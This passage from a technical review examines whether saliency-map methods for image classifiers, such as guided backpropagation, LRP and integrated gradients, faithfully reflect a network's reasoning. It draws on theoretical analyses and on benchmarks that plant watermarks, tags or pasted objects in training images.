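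The deconvnet and guided backpropagation therefore send only zeros and positive numbers to the filters below, whatever the class. The layers below then make the maps for two classes similar, since this step alone does not: in the example, the maps still start from different units.

### How little the chosen unit matters

A backward pass combines a starting signal, which selects the unit to explain, with information saved from the forward pass. The saved information consists of the pooling switches and, for the gradient and guided backpropagation, a record of which ReLUs were on. Mahendran and Vedaldi, in *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), call it the "bottleneck information". They reasoned that if a picture characterises a unit, selecting a different unit while keeping this information fixed should change the picture.

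They tried this with AlexNet and a photograph of a house, starting from the most active unit, a random unit, and a random positive mixture of all the units. They tested the deconvnet, the gradient and a hybrid that, like guided backpropagation, checks both signs at each ReLU. For each method, the pictures from the three starting points barely differed, especially in the final layer, where each unit is a class score.

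This casts doubt on how much Zeiler and Fergus's pictures show about individual feature maps. They made pictures of different maps from different photographs, which may explain much of the difference between a "dog face" picture and a "bird leg" picture. The map that seemed to respond to background grass would be a good test. If a deconvnet projection from another layer 5 unit on the same patches also showed the grass and left out the foreground, the original picture would show little about that map.

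The trained network still contributes something to the maps. The gradient and the hybrid emphasised the main object in a photograph, whichever class Mahendran and Vedaldi selected. They used the maps with a standard segmentation program to outline the objects in 4,276 photographs, then divided the area shared by the predicted and true outlines by the total area the two covered. With AlexNet, the average was 57% for the gradient, 56% for the hybrid and 48% for the deconvnet, compared with 46% for a fixed blob that did not depend on the photograph. Fewer than half of the object categories were among the 1,000 that AlexNet had learned. The maps evidently show where the network detects an object, but this does not explain why it chose a class.

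Mahendran and Vedaldi also changed the backward pass one part at a time. Without the backward ReLU, the object's edges disappeared. Replacing the switches with a rule that put every signal in the centre of its pooling block made the pictures only slightly less clear. This agrees with Springenberg and colleagues' finding that guided backpropagation works without switches.

The record kept from the forward pass has been compared to the phase of a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. The phase gives each wave's position and the amplitude gives its strength. Randomising the amplitudes but keeping the phases leaves the outlines in the image recognisable. In a network, the switches similarly record where filters responded, and the backward ReLU preserves the sign of the responses, so the outlines survive even when the starting signal is random. This analogy helps explain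 the pictures but doesn't prove why the outlines survive.

### Why guided backpropagation recovers the photograph

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel analyse a network that has one convolutional layer with ReLUs, followed by a fully connected layer that computes the class scores. They draw all the weights independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c. They prove that with enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image, whichever class it is supposed to explain.

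For example, suppose a two-pixel patch is (2, 0) and the filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The first two filters respond positively to the patch, so their ReLUs are on, and the backward pass adds a weighted copy of each to the map. If both copies have the same weight, they add up to (2, 0), which is the patch. This happens because filters that respond positively to a patch point towards it on average, and their other components cancel.

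For a patch y and a large number of random filters w, let v be the weight that connects a filter's response to the class score. The average contribution of a filter to the guided backpropagation map is

average of max(v, 0) × average of (w if w·y > 0, otherwise 0) = c/√(2π) × c/√(2π) · y/‖y‖

The result is a rescaled copy of the patch that doesn't depend on the particular filters or the class. The plain gradient keeps negative values of v, so its first factor is the average of v, which is zero. The deconvnet includes filters that didn't respond to the patch, so its second factor is the average of w, which is also zero. In both cases only noise is left. Guided backpropagation avoids both cancellations because it removes negative values of v and includes only filters that responded to the patch.

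To get from the patches to the whole image, the proof assumes that all patches have about the same length ‖y‖, and it ignores the image border. The first assumption is unrealistic for photographs, and dropping it changes the result in an interesting way. Suppose a strip of pixels steps from a brightness of 1 to a brightness of 4, and the patches are three pixels wide. Dividing each patch by its length and adding up the overlapping patches gives these values around the step:

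```
brightness      1      1      1      4      4      4
map            1.73   1.39   0.99   2.22   1.85   1.73
```

Both flat areas end up at 1.73, although one started four times as bright as the other, and the step between them becomes a dark line beside a bright one. Guided backpropagation should therefore produce something between a copy of the photograph and a drawing of its edges, even in the network the theorem assumes.

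The theorem also explains why small filters matter, since the number of filters needed grows with the number of weights in each. For filters of 3 × 3 pixels and three colours, which have 27 weights each, Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of a thousand are enough to keep the error below 0.1. In a fully connected layer, every unit has a weight for each of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image, so the layer would need millions of units by the same estimate.

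Max pooling brings the deconvnet closer to guided backpropagation. The switches send signals back only to the position that won each pooling block. The winner is usually positive, so the switches largely replace the deconvnet's missing check that a value was positive in the forward pass. Nie and colleagues' approximation treats every positive position as a winner, which is often false because a block can contain several positive values but only one winner. They acknowledge that the deconvnet therefore cannot recover the image perfectly, and suggest that this may cause the strange textures in its pictures.

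### From random weights to trained ones

Nie and colleagues argue that adding depth to a random network changes little, because the signals that reach the first layer still behave like independent random numbers with mean zero. Training is harder to account for, because trained weights are neither random nor independent, and the argument they give for trained networks is looser.

First, trained filters respond only to certain patterns. Patches that activate none of them, such as areas without edges, are lost from the visualisation, so a trained network should recover only part of the image. Second, Nie and colleagues found that the weights of two units in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 had similar histograms. They inferred that any unit in that layer, and hence any class, would produce almost the same picture.

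The second step has a gap. The lists (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have identical histograms but are opposites. Similar histograms would lead to similar pictures only if the weights were also arranged roughly at random, so that their differences averaged out. Nie and colleagues do not prove this, so for trained networks the claim depends on experiments.

Those experiments fit the theory well. In a random network with 256 filters, only guided backpropagation produced a recognisable picture of a cat. Adding max pooling made the deconvnet's picture recognisable too, as predicted. In a fully connected network, all three methods gave noise. Even when the fully connected network had 70,000 hidden units and the image was smaller, guided backpropagation produced a worse picture than it did in a CNN with 64 filters.

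Nie and colleagues used trained networks to make two maps of each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, one for each of two randomly chosen classes. The two maps differed much more with the gradient than with guided backpropagation or the deconvnet. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, while the other two maps stayed nearly the same.

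The result for the gradient seems to contradict Mahendran and Vedaldi, who saw little change when they selected another unit, but the two studies measured different things. Mahendran and Vedaldi looked at the general appearance of a few pictures, whereas Nie and colleagues added up differences between pixels. A gradient map can keep highlighting the same object while its individual values change, and because the map is so noisy, these changes add up to a large total.

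In the most informative experiment, Nie and colleagues combined trained and random layers in VGG-16. When only the early layers were trained, guided backpropagation showed most of the photograph. As they included more trained convolutional layers, more of the background disappeared. Training the fully connected layers made almost no difference. The map therefore does depend on what the convolutional layers have learned, but hardly at all on the layers that turn the resulting features into a class.

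*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) reports a bug in the code Adebayo and colleagues used for the sanity checks. The bug kept the guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM maps identical when the early layers were randomised. This makes one of the main results unreliable, that guided backpropagation maps hardly change even after every layer is randomised. The finding about the later layers still holds, because Sixt and colleagues also saw no change in the guided backpropagation map when they randomised the last layer of VGG-16. The bug may also partly explain why the guided Grad-CAM maps looked wrong to a reviewer.

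### Edges from a single filter

Adebayo and colleagues analysed an even simpler network to explain why saliency maps resemble the output of an edge detector. It applies one filter at every position, passes the responses through ReLUs and adds them up. In one dimension, with the filter (1, −2, 1), the output is

f(x) = Σᵢ ReLU(xᵢ₋₁ − 2xᵢ + xᵢ₊₁)

Each pixel appears in three of these terms. It has a weight of −2 in the term centred on it and a weight of 1 in the terms centred on its two neighbours. A term affects the gradient only if its ReLU is on. If aᵢ is 1 when the ReLU at position i is on and 0 when it is off, then

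∂f/∂xᵢ = aᵢ₋₁ − 2aᵢ + aᵢ₊₁

The brightness of the pixels has disappeared from the formula. Apart from the filter, the gradient depends only on which nearby ReLUs are on. The next example shows what happens at a step from dark to bright. It assumes that the strip continues unchanged at both ends and, like Adebayo and colleagues, counts a ReLU as on when its input is exactly zero:

```
strip              0    0    0    1    1    1
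filter response    0    0    1   -1    0    0
ReLU on?           1    1    1    0    1    1
gradient           0    0   -1    2   -1    0
```

The gradient is −1, 2, −1 at the edge and 0 elsewhere. It would be the same for a step from 0 to 0.01, so a barely visible scratch can appear as strongly as the outline of a bird.

The edge can remain when the filter changes. With the opposite filter, (−1, 2, −1), the gradient becomes 1, −2, 1, centred one pixel further left. A heat map of absolute values would look almost unchanged, even though every weight has changed sign. The filter (1, 1, 1), however, does remove the edge. It never gives a negative response to an image without negative values, so all its ReLUs stay on and the gradient is 3 everywhere.

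This calculation can't explain why the gradient passes the weight test and guided backpropagation fails it, because both methods give the same map here. The network adds up its responses with equal positive weights, so every backward signal that reaches a ReLU is 1, and guided backpropagation has nothing negative to remove. In Nie and colleagues' random network, where the class weights have both signs, the gradient is mostly noise. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only that "perhaps" a similar principle applies to networks with several convolutional layers.

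They also consider a linear model, f(x) = w·x, whose gradient is w everywhere. Their formula for integrated gradients contains a mistake. It has an extra α inside the integral, which produces w(x − x′)/2 instead of the correct

w(x − x′)

multiplied element by element. For the earlier function 3x₁ − 2x₂ at the point (1, 4), the halved scores add up to −2.5 instead of the output of −5, which violates completeness. The paper concludes that with random weights, integrated gradients returns a noisy version of the image. This still holds, because halving every score leaves a rescaled map unchanged.

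### How later layers lose their influence

The input-recovery theorem covers guided backpropagation, and an approximation extends it to deconvnets in networks with max pooling. Sixt and colleagues explain a similar failure in methods that distribute relevance, including a popular variant of LRP that passes on only positive contributions. Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backprop use the same rule. Under this rule, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries.

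Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes three quarters of its relevance to the unit directly below it and one quarter to the other unit in the layer below. An explanation of "cat" starts with all the relevance on the first unit, and an explanation of "dog" starts with all of it on the second.

| Layers passed | Relevance for "cat" | Relevance for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
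| 1 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.516, 0.484 | 0.484, 0.516 |
| 10 | 0.5005, 0.4995 | 0.4995, 0.5005 |

After ten layers, the two explanations are almost identical. Each layer mixes the relevance of the two units, and without negative numbers no later step can undo the mixing.

The theorem generalises this example. Consider an endless sequence of matrices A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, with no negative entries, that settles towards a limit. If no column of the limit is zero and no two columns are at right angles, the product of the matrices approaches a matrix of rank one:

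A₁A₂A₃ … → c γᵀ

Multiplying any signal v by a rank-one matrix cγᵀ gives (γᵀv)c, where γᵀv is a single number. The result always has the pattern c, and the signal from the last layer can change only its strength or sign. Saliency maps are usually rescaled before display, which also removes differences in strength.

This happens because each multiplication by a matrix without negative entries narrows the range of directions in which the columns can point. The columns of such a matrix all point into the same quarter of the plane, or its equivalent in more dimensions, and multiplying by another such matrix produces new columns that lie between the old ones. Negative entries can prevent this. For example, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) turns every signal by 45 degrees, so two signals that start at right angles stay at right angles.

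Real networks have a limited number of layers, so the speed at which the product converges matters. The theorem doesn't give a rate, but in simulations using random matrices with VGG-16's layer sizes, products of matrices without negative entries converged within about seven multiplications. Sixt and colleagues also tested real networks on 200 ImageNet photographs. They replaced the relevance at a late layer with two random signals, sent both back to the input and measured the cosine of the angle between the results, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, most of the modified methods reached at least 0.99. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the positive-only variant of LRP produced practically the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel".

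DeepLIFT did not converge. It compares each activation with its value for a reference image and lets positive and negative contributions influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too, as they had predicted. This strongly supports their explanation, because they changed only the feature they thought prevented convergence. Basic LRP, which also keeps negative values, did not converge either.

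The theorem does not cover guided backpropagation or the deconvnet, because their backward ReLUs make the process nonlinear. Where it does apply, the map still depends on part of the network. The pattern c depends on the photograph and the layers near the input, so randomising those layers can change the map considerably. Convergence is slower in convolutional layers, where relevance spreads only a short distance at each step. One version of LRP uses the basic rule in VGG-16's fully connected layers and a rule that favours positive contributions in the convolutional ones. Its maps change when the later layers are randomised, but mainly in how strongly they highlight each area, while the fine details within an area stay the same.

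Such a map may still be useful when it doesn't have to distinguish between classes. Sixt and colleagues give the example of brain scans, where small local features are enough to indicate Alzheimer's disease. They also note that the problem is easy to miss in photographs of a single object, because the same outline looks reasonable whichever class the network predicts.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) instead interprets the maps from modified backward rules as showing which information in the image the network used, and argues that it is a mistake to read them as importance scores for the pixels. This could explain why the maps depend only weakly on the weights yet reveal some spurious cues. The paper also criticises earlier theories for describing known behaviour without predicting anything new. That criticism is too harsh on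 Sixt and colleagues, who correctly predicted what would happen to the altered DeepLIFT.

### What complete and linear methods cannot reveal

Integrated gradients does not have the convergence problem, and its signed scores change under randomisation. But a map can depend on the network and still not provide the information a user needs. Sarpong and Commey attribute the failures in their survey to people using methods for questions the methods were not designed to address.

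Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are both complete and linear. Under their general definition, a method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

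With only one input, completeness determines the score, which is f(x) − f(x′). Let the input be x = 1 and the baseline x′ = 0, and compare three models:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Slope at 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each model is linear between 0 and 0.5 and linear from 0.5 onwards. A and B have the same score, but a small increase in the input raises A's output and lowers B's. A and C behave identically near x = 1, yet C's score is zero. A positive score therefore doesn't mean that increasing the input would increase the output, and a zero score doesn't mean that the input has no effect.

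The general theorem extends this to many inputs. For any behaviour of the model near x and any score, there is a model that has both. Suppose a user wants to decide between two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling, from the score alone. Whatever rule they use, the theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the rule's chance of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is its chance of ruling it out when the first is present. Each is taken for the model on which it is lowest. Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule can guarantee a better combination. The proof requires the baseline to include values outside the neighbourhood of x that the user cares about. It also requires a class of models flexible enough to bend as B and C do, and ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

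The plain gradient does better at one narrow task, which is showing whether the output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes in an input. It does this reliably because it does not depend on a distant baseline. The theorem does not apply to guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM or VisualBackProp, because their scores are not complete, but this is not evidence in their favour.

This impossibility result concerns the worst case, and training might rarely produce the models that mislead the user. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that even in a very simple family of curves, axⁿ − x with a random a, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the slope at x = 1 at least a quarter of the time, for a suitable baseline. They also trained ten networks on each of eight data sets and tested whether the scores could be used to tell which way to change an input to raise the output,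 and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP did little better than guessing. Simpler methods such as the gradient could do better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance.

The image result is weaker evidence against heat maps than it seems, because each question concerned a single pixel and people usually read heat maps by region. A method could locate an important region without ranking its pixels correctly. Bilodeau and colleagues extend their theorem to groups of inputs, but the extension does not show how often heat maps for trained image classifiers would mislead someone who looks at regions.

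They recommend defining the question and then answering it by running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. For example, one can test whether a classifier relies on a watermark in an X-ray by changing the watermark and recording the output. The occlusion and shifting experiments use the same approach, and it is just as difficult to choose a realistic alteration here.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of inputs by importance can be faithful, stable and complete when the inputs are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels are. Two equally accurate networks may rely on different pixels that carry nearly the same information, so a ranking that stays the same for both networks cannot be faithful to both. The proof assumes only the "Rashomon property", which is that equally good models can differ in this way in which inputs matter more. A computer program has checked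 that the result follows from this assumption, but not that the assumption holds for a particular kind of image classifier. The conflict also arises only when one ranking has to cover several networks, so someone studying a single trained network can give up stability and look for a ranking that is faithful to that network.

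## Tests on models whose reasoning is known in advance

For an ordinary classifier, nobody knows which pixels a faithful map should mark. Some researchers therefore plant a shortcut, such as a hospital tag on every X-ray with a certain diagnosis, and check whether the map marks it. Yona and Greenfeld used the same idea in their tasks with several objects per image.

Such a test can catch errors that a randomisation test misses. A map of random noise passes the weight test but fails this one, because it does not single out the tag. A planted feature also lets an experimenter distinguish a map that misses something the network uses from one that marks something it does not use.

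These tests are less realistic than tests on ordinary networks. A network that relies on one obvious tag is probably easier to explain than one that combines hundreds of weak cues. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that results from such tests might not transfer to real cases.

Altering the data also doesn't determine what the network will learn. If every dog in the training set stands in a bamboo forest, the network may recognise the dog, the bamboo or both. *XAI-Units* (2025) therefore pairs synthetic data with handcrafted models, whose weights the experimenter chooses. The two-pixel network on which VisualBackProp favoured the irrelevant red pixel is a tiny handcrafted model. Handcrafting makes the right answer certain, but the models are much simpler than trained classifiers. The main alternative is to train a network on data with planted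 features and check afterwards what it uses.

### Objects pasted onto scenes

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields. They made 1,000 images for each combination of ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene, 100,000 in all. They then trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene. Because every kind of object appears equally often in every kind of scene, a dog gives the scene network no information about the correct answer.

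The accuracy of the two networks confirms that they use different parts of the image. With ten classes, guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Test images | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object on a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |

A faithful map should therefore give the dog much more importance for the object network than for the scene network. Yang and Kim averaged each map over the object's pixels and subtracted the scene network's average from the object network's. Averages of 0.6 and 0.2 would give a score of 0.4. An edge detector would score 0, because it produces the same map for both networks.

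The comparison covered Grad-CAM, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and gradient times input. It also included TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept the user defines with example images. TCAV scored highest, closely followed by Grad-CAM.

In a finer version of the test, Yang and Kim trained ten scene networks and pasted dogs into one scene class for the first network, two for the second, and so on. When only the bamboo forests contained dogs, removing the dogs reduced the network's accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When all ten classes contained dogs, it fell only from 95% to 93%. The importance Grad-CAM assigned to the dogs fell closely in line with their usefulness to the network. Guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed and still showed the dogs' edges.

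Yang and Kim also looked for false positives within a single network. They adjusted the pixels of a dog until adding it to a scene left the network's class scores almost unchanged. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient gave the fewest false positives. Most of the other methods gave the region much more importance with the dog than without it in over 80% of the images.

This last result arises partly because Yang and Kim kept only the positive scores in the maps. Suppose the dog's head contributes 3 to a class score and its body contributes −3. The dog has no overall effect, and a signed map would correctly show the two parts cancelling. Once the negative scores are removed, the map shows only the head's contribution and seems to credit the dog with an effect it doesn't have.

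The plain gradient did well on false positives but poorly in the comparison of the two networks, probably because its speckle covers the whole image, so its map changes little whether or not the dog matters.

### Making sure the network uses the planted feature

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, then trained a small CNN to tell birds from dogs. The network also told empty skies from empty bamboo forests with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to use the background.

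Adebayo and colleagues compared 15 methods on 190 images, using SSIM to measure how closely each map matched a mask that covered the whole background but not the animal. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, including the deconvnet at 0.60, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored below 0.08. They then used a more lenient mask, whose background values came from the same method's map of the empty background. With this mask, all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and VarGrad scored highest.

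They conclude that the maps identify the misleading background. A good match to the lenient mask is weak evidence for this, because a method can achieve it by drawing the same bamboo stalks whether or not the dog is there, as an edge detector would.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) raise a more basic objection in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*. They trained a network on the same data and found that it was accurate on the background alone and on the animals alone. The 97% figure therefore shows that the network can use the background, but doesn't show that it ignores the dog. A faithful map might have to mark both, and scoring it against the mask would then penalise it for marking the dog.

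Zhou and colleagues make a similar objection to Yang and Kim's experiment, since a network can recognise a bamboo forest from the bamboo even if the forest always contains a dog. This is a fair criticism of the series with varying numbers of dogs, although the fall from 97% to 78% shows that the network relied on the dog to some extent. The objection does not affect the main comparison between the object and scene networks, because the pasted object contained no information about the scene.

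To force a network to use the planted feature, Zhou and colleagues made the original image useless for predicting the label. They randomly reassigned the labels on photographs of two easily confused bird species, such as two kinds of tern. They then added an artefact, such as a watermark, to every image whose new label was positive. A network that ignored the artefact would be right half the time on average. On a test set of 200 images, its chance of reaching 95% accuracy would be less than 1 in 10⁴³.

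They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks in this way, using five kinds of artefact: a watermark, blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe with altered colours and a stripe of random pixels. About 70 of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. For those networks, they measured the share of each map's total absolute importance that fell in the area where the artefact could appear. They expected nearly 100%, even for images without the artefact, because its absence is the network's evidence for the negative class.

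They tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's responses when parts of the image are hidden. No method consistently gave the area close to 100% of the importance. SHAP did best, but when the area covered 40% of the image, SHAP gave it only 69% of the importance on average, compared with 40% for a random map. The maps often marked a watermark better when it was present than when the network was responding to its absence.

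This measure is strict. Suppose a watermark covers 5% of the image and its pixels are ten times as bright in the map as the others. A viewer would notice it immediately, but it would receive only 0.5/(0.5 + 0.95), or about 34%, of the total importance. A low share therefore doesn't necessarily mean a person would miss the artefact.

The trends are more informative because they are less affected by faint importance spread over the rest of the image. As a network became more accurate during training, it must have relied more on the artefact, so the artefact's share of the importance should have risen. It rose clearly only for SHAP with watermarks. SHAP also marked large watermarks better than small ones, but people most need help with artefacts that are hard to see.

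In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues kept each original label with a probability between 0.5 and 1, so that the birds could become informative again. The Shapley value, the rule on which SHAP is based, then gives a minimum share for the artefact. If the probability is 0.7 and the network is always right, accuracy is 0.5 without any information and at most 0.7 with the birds alone. Adding the artefact raises accuracy by 0.5 when there is no other information and by at least 0.3 when the birds are already present. The average is at least 0.4, or 80% of the total gain of 0.5. SHAP's share for watermarks fell as the birds became more informative, as it should, but its shares for the other artefacts showed no such trend.

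### Wrong labels and unfamiliar images

Adebayo and colleagues also introduced faults that do not correspond to any part of the image. They flipped 10% of the training labels, then compared the maps of the mislabelled images with maps from a network trained on the correct labels. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. Someone checking the training data for errors would therefore learn little from these maps.

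Next, they ran pictures of clothes from Fashion MNIST through networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet, and compared the maps with those from a network trained on clothes. For the plain gradient, the SSIM was between 0.57 and 0.70, while the rank correlation was within 0.003 of zero. The maps looked alike, presumably because they all showed the outline of the same garment, but their rankings of pixels by importance were unrelated.

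To test whether people could catch the faults, they asked 54 participants to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog breed classifiers. Each participant saw photographs, the network's predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend the network for sale. The table gives the median ratings for three of the conditions.

| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
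|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Misleading background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants rejected the network trained on wrong labels, and the networks with random weights in the top layer, mainly because their predictions were wrong. The maps mattered more in the case of the misleading background. Most participants said the map did not highlight the part they expected, but some recommended the network anyway. The task may have been unusually easy, because anyone can see where the dog is. Adebayo and colleagues note that people might rely less on the predictions when they know nothing about the subject.

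### Confirming a shortcut and discovering one

In these experiments the researchers knew which feature they had planted, but an engineer checking a hospital's neural network usually doesn't know what shortcut to look for, or whether there is one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how much this knowledge matters in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

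The researchers used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of ten dog breeds, and trained a small CNN and a ResNet-50. They added one of three signals to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. For hands, that class was children before puberty.

To confirm that a network used the signal, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes. For example, if adding the tag moved 180 of 200 such images into the pre-puberty class, the network's "spurious score" would be 0.9. They classed a network as relying on the signal if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. The spurious score is a better check than accuracy on the background alone because it measures whether the signal overrides the rest of the image.

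The table shows how closely the maps of tagged images matched a mask that marked only the tag, as measured by SSIM.

| Method | Hands, network uses tag | Hands, network ignores tag | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

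Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps can confirm a visible shortcut that the user already suspects, but are prone to false alarms. The false alarms undermine the confirmation, because a highlighted tag is poor evidence that the network relies on it. For the dogs, the scores were nearly the same whether or not the network used the tag, and the gradient maps matched the mask slightly better when the network ignored the tag.

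The maps were even less useful for the blurred background. Even when the network relied on the blur, they matched its location with an SSIM of only 0.13 to 0.35 across the three data sets. However, another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison on hand X-rays, which is hard to reconcile with the lower figures.

Discovering an unsuspected shortcut is harder because the user may never look at an image that contains the tag. If 1% of a hospital's X-rays have the tag and an engineer inspects the maps for 50 random X-rays, the chance that none of them has it is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. The user also needs to generate the maps for the class the tag indicates.

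The faulty network's maps might still look odd on images without the tag, so Adebayo and colleagues compared them with a normal network's maps of the same images. For hands, the SSIM was 0.75 with guided backpropagation, so its maps gave little sign of the fault. With the other three methods it was 0.35 to 0.39, which they class as weak similarity. But an engineer normally has no fault-free copy of the network to compare, and an unusual map of a hand doesn't show that a hospital tag is the cause. Comparing two normal networks trained from different starting weights would give a useful baseline, since their maps may differ as much.

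*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a score for comparing types of explanation when the shortcut is unknown, and argues, more optimistically, that some types may be effective for discovering it. Even if a statistical comparison can detect a difference between explanations, a person still has to notice it and work out its cause.

Adebayo and colleagues tested this step with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They warned one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts but not the other. The table shows the median recommendation for the faulty network, on the same 1-to-5 scale.

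| Participants saw | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, no type of explanation led participants to clearly reject the network, although SmoothGrad made them more cautious than predictions alone did. A warning did not change the median for SmoothGrad, so its maps were unconvincing even to participants who knew what to look for. Only participants who were both warned and given TCAV rejected the network. TCAV names the concept it tests, but someone must first think to test for a hospital tag.

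An engineer who already suspects that the model relies on the tag can test this without a saliency map by altering the images, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, which is also how the spurious score works. Saliency maps would be most valuable for finding signals that nobody suspects yet, but the evidence for them is weakest for that use.

A recent experiment casts further doubt on using saliency maps for confirmation. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) revisit a well-known case in which LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses. The watermark was more common in that class, so researchers took the map as evidence that the network had learned a shortcut. Clark and colleagues asked whether LRP would also have highlighted a harmless watermark.

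One study trained CNNs to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third, on none. The networks in the first group must have used the watermark, because their chance of ranking a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when equal numbers of cats and dogs in the test data had watermarks.

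Clark and colleagues then measured importance with deconvolution, integrated gradients, a version of SHAP and two versions of LRP, and divided the average for the watermarked area by the average for the whole image. The ratio was about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it, however they had trained the network. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio. Whether the watermark had been informative or harmless in training explained only 2% to 3%.

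They conclude that the maps mainly show which parts of the test image stand out. As further evidence, they reversed the brightness encoding, so that low numbers stood for bright pixels. This left the pictures and the networks' accuracy essentially unchanged, but SHAP and one version of LRP now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without a watermark. Deconvolution still gave it more, as did an edge filter.

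The highlighted watermarks may not all have been errors, because a harmless watermark can still affect a network's output. Networks that had never seen a watermark became slightly less accurate when one appeared, and those trained on harmless watermarks may have had to compensate for this effect. Clark and colleagues also ignored the signs of the attribution values, which might have distinguished evidence for "dog" from a disturbance that the network corrects. But many heat maps leave out the signs too, so their users could easily mistake a harmless watermark for a shortcut.

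### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

One way to avoid arguments about what a feature means is to define its importance by the network's own response. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, build on FunnyBirds, a benchmark of computer-drawn birds made of separate parts. The computer can redraw a bird without its beak, so the altered image has no grey patch or hole. The importance of part j in image x is then

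gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without part j)

If removing the beak lowers the class score from 6 to 2 and removing the wings lowers it from 6 to 5, the correct importance values are 4 for the beak and 1 for the wings. A saliency map should rank the beak first, even if an ornithologist would have looked at the wings.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended this approach to black-and-white images, tables and time series. They tested nine widely used methods and reported significant limitations. Their ground truth has the same weakness as occlusion. If the network could recognise a bird from either the beak or the wings alone, both count as unimportant.

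*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) tests Grad-CAM and related methods on circles, squares and triangles placed on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. Some of the shapes are very small, which is hard for methods that produce coarse blobs. Since the background does not predict the class, the paper assumes that the network uses the shape, and it counts a map as correct if it highlights the whole shape and nothing else. But the network might use only part of the shape. If it told a square from a circle by a single corner, a faithful map would highlight only that corner and score lower for leaving out the rest.

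None of these benchmarks settles which saliency method to trust. *XAI-Units* gives the most certain answers because its models are handcrafted, but they are also the least like a trained image classifier. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues test the behaviour of trained models, but only with methods that rely on the model's inputs and outputs. Their results therefore do not apply directly to guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM or VisualBackProp, which all use the network's internal activity.

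## Feature images made by optimisation, tested on people and on altered networks

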